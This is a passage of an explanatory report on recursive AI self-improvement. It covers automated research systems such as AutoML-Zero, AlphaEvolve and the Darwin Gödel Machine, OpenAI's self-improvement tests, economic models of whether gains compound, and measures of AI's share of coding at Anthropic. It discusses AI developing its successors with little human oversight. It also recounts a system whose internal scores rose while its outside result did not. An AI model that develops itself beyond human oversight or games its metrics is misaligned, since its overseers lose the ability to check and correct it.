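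Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people chances to understand the work and keep control of it. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those chances, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In a footnote to their guide, he and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Ball, who works at OpenAI, objects to policies that treat every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, because developers have long used AI this way. But he too supports laws to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

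## Whether skill at building AI can be separated from general ability

If building AI is a distinct ability, some systems should be good at it and poor at nearly everything else, and some generally capable systems should be bad at it. Chess meets both conditions. AlphaZero plays it better than any human but can't read text, and language models, which have much broader abilities, would lose badly to AlphaZero. If building AI instead takes ordinary research skill, a system's skill at it should rise and fall with its ability at other demanding intellectual work.

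### Programs that search for learning algorithms

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, is about as narrow as such a system can be. It searched for complete learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each candidate had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. In the spam filter, these parts would set every word's number to zero, add up the numbers in a message, and add or subtract one after a mistake. AutoML-Zero built the parts from basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers, without a ready-made neural network or a ready-made method for training one.

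AutoML-Zero's search imitated evolution. It drew a few candidate algorithms at random from a population and picked the one that learned to sort small images into two classes most accurately. It then added a copy of that algorithm with a random change, such as an extra instruction, and removed the oldest member of the population. Over many generations, the search reinvented simple neural networks, the standard way of training them, and refinements that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the training data. On larger versions of the images, the best evolved algorithm was right about 84% of the time, against about 82% for a simple network designed by people. Real and colleagues had supplied the operations, the three-part frame, the images and the search procedure.

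A system such as AutoML-Zero can have some skill at making learning algorithms without having any general ability. Its skill was modest, though, since it mostly rediscovered methods people already knew, on tasks much smaller than the ones that mattered in 2020.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind got further in a paper in *Nature* (2025). In reinforcement learning, researchers normally write the rule by which an agent learns from its rewards. Here, a second neural network supplied the rule. It took in the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and set new targets for its predictions and actions. A population of agents learned 57 Atari games under the current rule, and the system then adjusted the rule in the direction that would have raised their scores. The researchers left many of the predictions without a fixed meaning, so that this process could also determine what was worth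 predicting.

The rule it discovered did better on Atari than every existing rule, including ones researchers had refined for years. It also beat several leading methods on games not used in the search. Rules discovered on a more varied set of games did even better on unfamiliar tasks. People supplied the games, the design of both networks, the measure of success and the computing power.

This is much stronger evidence than AutoML-Zero, because the system improved on the best human work and could do nothing else. The system is still far from building a successor. The rule trains agents in settings where they are scored automatically, and a company replacing its language model would still need someone to do every other step, from gathering the data to testing for safety. One part of the ability to build AI can therefore exist without general ability, but the other parts might require it.

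### General models inside narrow systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also works by evolution, but its changes come from language models instead of chance. People supply a program to improve and an automatic test, and the versions that score best become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve's own language models are Gemini models, so it helped, very slightly, to train their next version.

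The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by a team that included Jeff Clune, searches for improvements to the code of a coding agent, which is a language model plus the instructions and tools around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. It adds promising versions to the archive, so later rounds can start from any of them. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. The changes included letting the model view part of a file instead of the whole file, and having it make several attempts and choose the best. The model's weights did not change. Clune and his colleagues supplied the model, the problems and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify next.

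More systems like this have appeared in 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several, including Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, which repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and checks whether the model learns better. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search for faster ways to train a small model and reported that its agents beat the human baseline. AIDE², the agent that edits itself from one round to the next, relies on an outer loop to judge each change by testing it on separate benchmarks. In all three cases, people decided in advance what would count as an improvement.

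A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes a system that carries out post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, without human help. The lab is unusually open about how narrow the result is. The system improved one model with 30 billion weights, and the outside check was a single public leaderboard. Runs on models with 120 and 550 billion weights show only that the process works from start to finish at those sizes, because there is no public human result to compare them with. At one point the system's internal scores reached record highs while its result on the outside measure did not improve. According to the lab, the system then stopped trying to raise the internal score and looked for changes that would improve the outside result. If this holds up on other tasks, the system would be doing more than optimising towards a fixed target, because it would also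 be noticing when a measurement has stopped being meaningful, as researchers have to.

Each of these systems does one narrow job, but its proposals come from a language model trained on text about mathematics, chips and programming, and the quality of that model matters. AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers let it use only a small language model. AutoML-Zero needed no general ability because it made random changes and discarded nearly all of them, which only works when a computer can test each candidate in a fraction of a second. When each test means training a real model, a system has to make sensible guesses, and general models have so far been the best source of such guesses about code.

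The rule Oh and colleagues discovered is an exception, because it involved no language model and still beat the best human designs. Narrow search may achieve more in the future, but the systems that now contribute to frontier models mostly draw on general ability. This fits the view that skill at building AI is ordinary research skill.

### Five tests of the parts

Developers also test general models on parts of this skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers five such tests. It came out on 17 November with two models, GPT‑6.2 Astra, which is meant for the hardest projects, and GPT‑6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.

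In Internal Research Debugging, the model must use the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment to identify what went wrong. Claude did similar work when it traced Anthropic's crashing jobs to one debugging flag. The task requires some knowledge of how models train, but also the patience and logic that any programmer needs to find a bug.

In KernelGen 1P, the model has to write a kernel, a small program that carries out a single calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. The kernel has to run faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and give the same output. Training repeats such calculations an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel saves money. People can write kernels without knowing anything about how a language model learns, and the same skill would speed up a weather simulation.

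The NanoGPT test is more directly relevant to this question. The model being tested has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy in predicting text. It might change the small model's architecture, the optimisation method or the order of the data. A change that makes each training step faster may also make the small model learn less from each step, so the model being tested has to find changes that reduce the total training time.

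In PostTrainBench Lite, the model under test must improve an already trained model at a specified task by training it further, within a fixed budget of time and computing power. The public benchmark *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent four small base models and ten hours. In the first published results, the best agent's models scored about 23% on average, against 51% for the versions refined by the models' own developers. On the narrower task of calling software tools correctly, one agent scored 89%, against the developers' 67%. The agents evidently found it much easier to train a model for one measurable purpose than to make it good at many things.

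In MLE-Bench Revised, the AI being tested trains and refines a machine-learning model on data from a competition. OpenAI scores the trained model's predictions on held-back examples and ranks them against reference solutions. The original MLE-Bench used 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. Much of this work is ordinary data science that a bank or hospital might need.

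The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card, was most struck by Astra's NanoGPT score, which he called a huge jump. He took it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from unhelpful to very helpful at a task once it is good enough. He also wished OpenAI had been more curious about scores that fell. These uneven changes are weak evidence against the idea of a single AI-building skill. An improvement in such a skill should raise scores across the tests, but some tests may be too easy or too noisy to show it.

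An earlier OpenAI model also shows that a system can do much of the work of building AI without being able to do all of it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT‑5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. It also scored 16.2 points more than GPT‑5.5 on a new internal benchmark of self-improvement. Yet Luna was the cheapest and fastest of the family's three models, not a successor, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the three High for self-improvement, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later added context to the post-training claim, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system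 card doesn't mention the episode.

All five tests have a definite goal that someone at OpenAI chose. The model never has to decide which question is worth asking, or whether a disappointing result means the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small. Mowshowitz thinks the tests alone don't give a great picture of a model's ability, but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with what its staff learn from using the model.

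### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested the missing part by giving agents two research questions, each from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. After an agent wrote its own paper, an author of the original, who had already spent months on the question, graded it as a conference reviewer would.

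One question was about the "personas", or characters, that a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can go wrong without warning when new data differ from its training data, as when a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient. The agent had to design a detector for these changes.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, including a one-day extension. They had $3,000 of language model credit, GPU time for experiments, a computer of their own and access to the open web. They could delegate work to other agents and have AI tools review their drafts.

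The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly everything that broke. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. The agents needed a human for only one technical obstacle, a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

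The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The problems began when those ideas first produced bad results. In the work on tables, the agent considered six approaches and dismissed all of them within fourteen hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It never went back to them, though more than a hundred hours remained. Instead, it argued that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim from an example.

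The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

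Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT‑5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their set-up had caused the poor results. This agent did clearly better at finding data, because it found a real dataset in which the data had changed. But it spent most of its $3,000 trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing, and the money ran out in just over two days. Again, the experiments were too small and the agent contributed nothing new.

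Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released their reviews and logs, except those for the paper that is still unpublished. The result reflects what agents could do in mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since stronger models, including GPT‑6.2 Astra, have come out since.

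Other AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know that AI had written them. One of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and acceptance depends a good deal on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

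The rejections reflect general weaknesses in the agents. They gave up good ideas too early, misjudged how much time they had and treated serious criticisms like minor ones. An agent with these habits would probably do poor biology as well, so the failure of Claude Opus 4.8 at this kind of AI research, despite its ability in many other subjects, does not establish that AI research takes a distinct ability. Kirgis and colleagues point to the same weaknesses elsewhere. Language models still do poorly on trick questions with a false premise, and in an experiment at Epoch AI, leading models that could keep notes on their mistakes got no better at a complex board game in 30 attempts.

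The clearest division in these results is between engineering and judgement. The engineering skill is clearly general, since a similar set-up with an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app on its own. Judgement looks general too, but the evidence is indirect. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a related method in the natural sciences, but with different agents, published papers, and graders who had not written the papers. A fair comparison would give the same agents unpublished questions from AI and from another science, and have the original authors grade both.

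Extended reasoning also helped. In trial runs without it, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the authors. With more reasoning, the agents read and wrote better, though their papers still failed. The setting makes a model think longer about everything, so it might not have made such a visible difference if AI research drew on a separate skill.

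### Astra and Sol

OpenAI rated GPT‑6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT‑6.2 Sol below High. According to Mowshowitz, their scores are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also puts Sol within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. It seems that the two models have nearly the same general ability but only Astra is good enough at building AI to be rated High.

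Comparing Astra and Sol shows less than that, partly because each rating records only whether a model reached a threshold. Their different ratings could reflect a tiny difference on the research tests or an enormous one.

The index has the opposite weakness because a single number can hide differences that cancel out, such as one model being better at mathematics and the other at following instructions. Mowshowitz notes that several other tests showed substantial differences between Astra and Sol. On those tests, Astra's lead in AI research would look like part of a general lead, so whether the pair is evidence for a distinct ability depends on the measure used.

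Comparing two models can't show how closely two abilities are related, even with perfect measurements. The correlation across the pair is exactly 1 if one model is ahead on both abilities and −1 if each is ahead on one, whatever the relationship is among models in general. The comparison would be more informative if Sol were better than Astra at most things but much worse at AI research, because harder research tests couldn't explain that difference. They could explain the present case, in which the same model leads on everything, because a slightly better model will sometimes pass a hard test that a slightly worse one fails.

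A company can also deliberately separate skill at building AI from general ability. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, on their research questions because, they write, Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. How strongly this supports separation depends on how Anthropic limited the model. A model that refuses to help with AI research may still have the skill. If training could remove the skill and leave the model equally good at programming and experimental science, that would be strong evidence that the skill is distinct. Kirgis and colleagues did ask Fable 5 to improve the software around their agents after the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done, but the limits on the model make that failure hard to interpret.

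A better test would use many models from several companies. It would measure how scores on a kernel-writing test usually rise with scores on a general index, then identify the models that score higher than their index predicts. If the same models also do better than predicted in debugging, NanoGPT training and post-training, they share something that the index doesn't capture, which could be a distinct skill at building AI or just extra practice at such tasks. If doing better than predicted on one test doesn't make a model more likely to do so on the others, there is no single AI-building skill beyond general ability.

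## Whether gains in AI research compound

AI research could speed itself up even if it takes only ordinary skill, because what it produces can do more research. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Gains compound if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. Good took this for granted and Chalmers made it an explicit assumption, but neither quantified it. Economists have since tried to, using an existing model of how research drives growth.

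### Duplication and harder ideas

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it relates the growth of software efficiency, *A*, to the amount of research labour, *L*. In Ord's notation, with ^ meaning "to the power of":

speed at which *A* rises = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed team would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

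If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, was also growing exponentially.

Full automation of AI research would change where the researchers come from. The amount of research labour would equal the computing power available to run AI researchers, *C*, multiplied by software efficiency. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

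speed at which *A* rises = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Greater efficiency makes the next idea harder to find, but it now also supplies more researchers to look for it. The model usually holds computing power fixed, because new chips take much longer to arrive than new software. If λ is greater than β, the exponent on *A* is above 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.

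The letter *r* has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Acceleration starts at 1 under both definitions, but the two values usually differ otherwise. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

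The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ and β were both half as large, the ratio would still be 2, but the exponent would fall to 1.25, and each doubling would take 84% as long as the last instead of 71%.

### An example with a six-month doubling

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. If the returns to research effort are 1.2, then β is about 0.83, and each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. The second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8. Because the times shrink by a constant proportion, their total is finite, and any number of doublings would fit within about 55 months.

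If the returns are 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The second takes 7.1 months, and the tenth takes more than two years. Efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage every year.

| Returns to research effort | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | About 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
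| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | About 3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest difference in returns greatly changes how long they take: three years at returns of 1.2, but twelve at 0.8. The difference would be hard to see at the start, because the first three doublings take about 16 months at 1.2 and about 22 months at 0.8, and measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide a gap of that size for some time.

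### Estimates from published papers

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field each year. For software efficiency, they used earlier estimates of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They then found the values of λ and β that best explained the two trends.

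The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value is 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would become at these returns. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that the returns stay the same and that nothing else slows progress.

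The value of λ is a weak point in the calculation. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their progress by about 2.6, as if they never duplicated work and also made one another more productive. Ho and Whitfill regard exponents above 1 as unrealistic, but hope the data can still give a reasonable estimate of the ratio of λ to β, even though they can't estimate each separately. But the 17 months depend on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If the ratio stays at about 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 months when λ is 0.5. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but governments would have about a third longer to react in the first and about two and a half times as long in the second.

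Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Language models use residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision researchers who developed them. Ho and Whitfill used efficiency figures averaged over several years, so they had to assume that progress was steady. The arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have sped it up.

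Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's inputs since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research input and staff for one-third, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts the returns at about 0.96. But OpenAI also uses ideas from academic researchers, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth rate of the input and raise the estimated returns, perhaps above 1.

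Chan and colleagues give another reason the estimates could be too high. Software improved while computing power was also growing very quickly, and some improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips, they might find fewer improvements of this kind. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out progress in post-training and in the tools around a model. They also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the model runs once trained.

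Even good data would not remove all the uncertainty, because Jones built his model for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that the model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it implies almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also counts researchers without accounting for their intelligence, even though unlimited copies of GPT‑2, a language model from 2019, would discover very little. The evidence leans towards returns above 1, but not strongly enough to rule out a loop that fades.

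### Can researchers replace experiments?

All of these calculations assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the research effort. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't add any chips. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries. Ho and Whitfill adjust these figures to cover research staff and their shares in the company, and conclude that computing makes up about two-thirds of the research input.

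In the simplest model with two inputs, doubling the researchers while the chips stay the same would then raise total research effort by only 26%. This would cut the earlier estimates of returns to a third, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so the loop would fade in all three fields.

That model, called Cobb-Douglas, assumes that companies can substitute chips for researchers to a particular degree. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the actual degree from the behaviour of AI companies. They measured it as the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of chips to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips.

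If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments are worth running. The condition for an explosion is then the original one, that λ is greater than β. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, no matter how many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

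The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and wages became a smaller share of the companies' research spending. When one input gets cheaper and takes up more of the budget, companies must be using it to replace the other. On this reading, the elasticity is 2.58, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

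Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of nearly full-size experiments it could run, because small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. If researchers could replace these experiments, companies would have shifted their budgets towards staff. The share spent on wages fell, so AI research seems to require both researchers and large experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

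The same fall in the share of wages therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the first possibility. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so reversed it.

But the data behind the other version are worse. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. They acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. With only 27 observations, neither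 version is strong evidence.

A ceiling on the speedup could also be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where researchers and computing power complement each other only mildly, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.8. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster, enough to fit two and a half years of progress into a month. At an elasticity near zero, the same researchers would make hardly any difference.

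Whether gains compound depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up research but still leaves a limit on its pace. That limit would keep rising only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small runs.

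Ho and Whitfill propose studying this directly. A company or funder could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much budget size affects what they discover. Others could check whether the algorithms that do best in small training runs also do best in large ones. The most informative tests would require a full-size training run, which only a few companies can afford.

### The time from one model to the next

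At returns of 1.2, infinitely many doublings in the example would fit into 55 months. On a graph, the curve would rise towards a vertical asymptote at the 55-month mark. Hardly anyone expects this, but Ord asked what would have to be true for growth even to head in that direction, and found that it takes much more than returns above 1.

Part of the reason is the form of the equation. When growth depends on *A* raised to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote, but other equations do not behave this way. Ord's example is growth in proportion to *A* multiplied by its logarithm, which could occur if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Efficiency would eventually outgrow any exponential but would still be finite on every date. Similarly, if an AI system's ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after,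 its growth would be accelerating, but it would never reach an asymptote if that pattern continued.

The more important reason is that AI development moves in steps. In the equation, every improvement takes effect as soon as it is found, whereas a company's AI researchers run on the current model until the next one is ready. Ord calls the time from one model to the next the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit before any given date. Each generation brings a finite improvement, so the total by that date is also finite, however large the improvements become.

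An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and even a small fixed improvement in each would produce an asymptote. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, six, four, three and so on), the times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

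Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more. Suppose every generation takes exactly three months, and no improvement reaches the AI researchers until the next model is ready. With returns of 1.2 and the same starting pace as in the six-month example, software would be about 3.3 times as efficient after a year, compared with 4.4 times in the continuous model. The gap would be far larger after 54 months and 18 training runs, when software would be about 3,800 times as efficient, compared with about 28 billion times in the continuous model. The continuous model reaches infinity a month later.

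Training time also matters for Chan and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold increase in pace within 17 months. At that pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, or six to seven times during one three-month training run. Either each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last, or most of the gains would have to reach the AI systems doing the research between runs. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the things that could slow the loop but leave them out of their calculation.

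Some loops are much faster than pre-training, and others are much slower. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, whereas developing a new way to print circuits on chips can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same, since they affect only a small part of what makes it good at research. He thinks every loop probably takes some minimum time.

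He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. AI would first shorten the generation time, which would accelerate progress. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential, at a much faster rate than today's, and it would level off as the systems approached some upper limit. Progress never becomes infinitely fast in this sequence, but that is not very reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

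Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth will approach an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. An estimate of returns above 1 is some evidence that growth will accelerate, but the returns could fall next year, or the generation time could stop shrinking.

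### Improvements that get lost or shared

A discovery helps the next round of research only if it gets into the next system. It may fail a test or wait months for review. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes these failures and delays in a "reproduction number", similar to the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. A small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1.

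Suppose a small step forward in research ability would raise research productivity by 3% if its full benefit reached the next system, but also makes further progress 2% harder. If half of the benefit reaches the next system, productivity rises by 1.5%, so the reproduction number is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, and the gain dies away. If 80% does, productivity rises by 2.4%, so the number is 1.2 and the gain grows.

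In the simple model of full automation, Burtsev's number is λ/β multiplied by the share of each gain that isn't lost. If λ/β is 1.2 and a fifth of every gain is lost, the result is 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1. Most published estimates of λ/β are close enough to 1 for losses of this size to matter. Nobody has yet measured the share, and Burtsev treats the numbers in his scenarios as illustrations.

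In this model, a company can cross the threshold without its AI reaching any particular level of ability. A fairly weak system could be enough if its contributions reliably reached the next version, while a stronger one could fall short if most of its work never passed review. Extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a steep rise in benchmark scores doesn't show that gains are compounding. A company that has just crossed the threshold may also notice nothing unusual at first.

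Burtsev also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however much research the company does. This fits Ord's argument that the length of the cycle matters as much as the size of the improvements. Growth can also stop when ideas within one approach to AI run out, and start again after a breakthrough such as a new architecture.

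Companies also learn from each other. Suppose each of two companies carries over 0.7 of a gain into its own next cycle and passes 0.4 to the other. In either company alone, the gain would shrink each cycle. But if both start with the same gain, each has 1.1 times as much after one cycle, and the amount keeps growing. An auditor who examined the companies separately would find both below the threshold for compounding, although together they were above it.

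### Partial automation and loops outside software

Full automation is the simplest case to analyse, but people still do part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that the basic model combines. A more efficient system does more of the tasks that AI can already do, whereas a more capable one also takes over tasks that only people could do before. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here. The work that people still do sets a limit, which gains in capability can raise but gains in efficiency alone can't. Until automation is complete, the loop can accelerate for long only if the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking. The paper doesn't account for possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

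*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, includes those shortages along with limits on data and human labour. Each can reduce how much a better model improves research. Citing that work, Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

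Other changes to the model make an explosion more likely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider a whole economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, as chips and design software already help each other. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Software could therefore contribute to an explosion even with returns below 1, if other sectors supplied enough additional feedback.

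In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to an asymptote within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. But Ord's argument applies to the asymptote, since an economy can't keep shortening the time it takes to build chip factories without limit. The six-year figure is better read as a sign that growth could become very fast than as a forecast of timing.

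Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective probabilities that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software alone, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for the production of more chips. If these estimates are roughly right, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest to start, because they depend on factories, so people would have more time to anticipate them.

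## How much AI now speeds up AI research

The software loop can only be as strong as the help AI gives to AI research. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on this help, but most measure the amount of work, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, and more work does not always bring faster progress. METR made the most thorough estimate of progress itself, concluding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

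### Who writes Anthropic's code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

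Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what an eightfold rise in the amount of code would imply if engineers' other work limits how much code they produce. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. If coding took no time, the engineer could do twice as much of the other work, so the amount of code could only double. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Claude may speed up the other work as well, or engineers may have it write code they would not have bothered with before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

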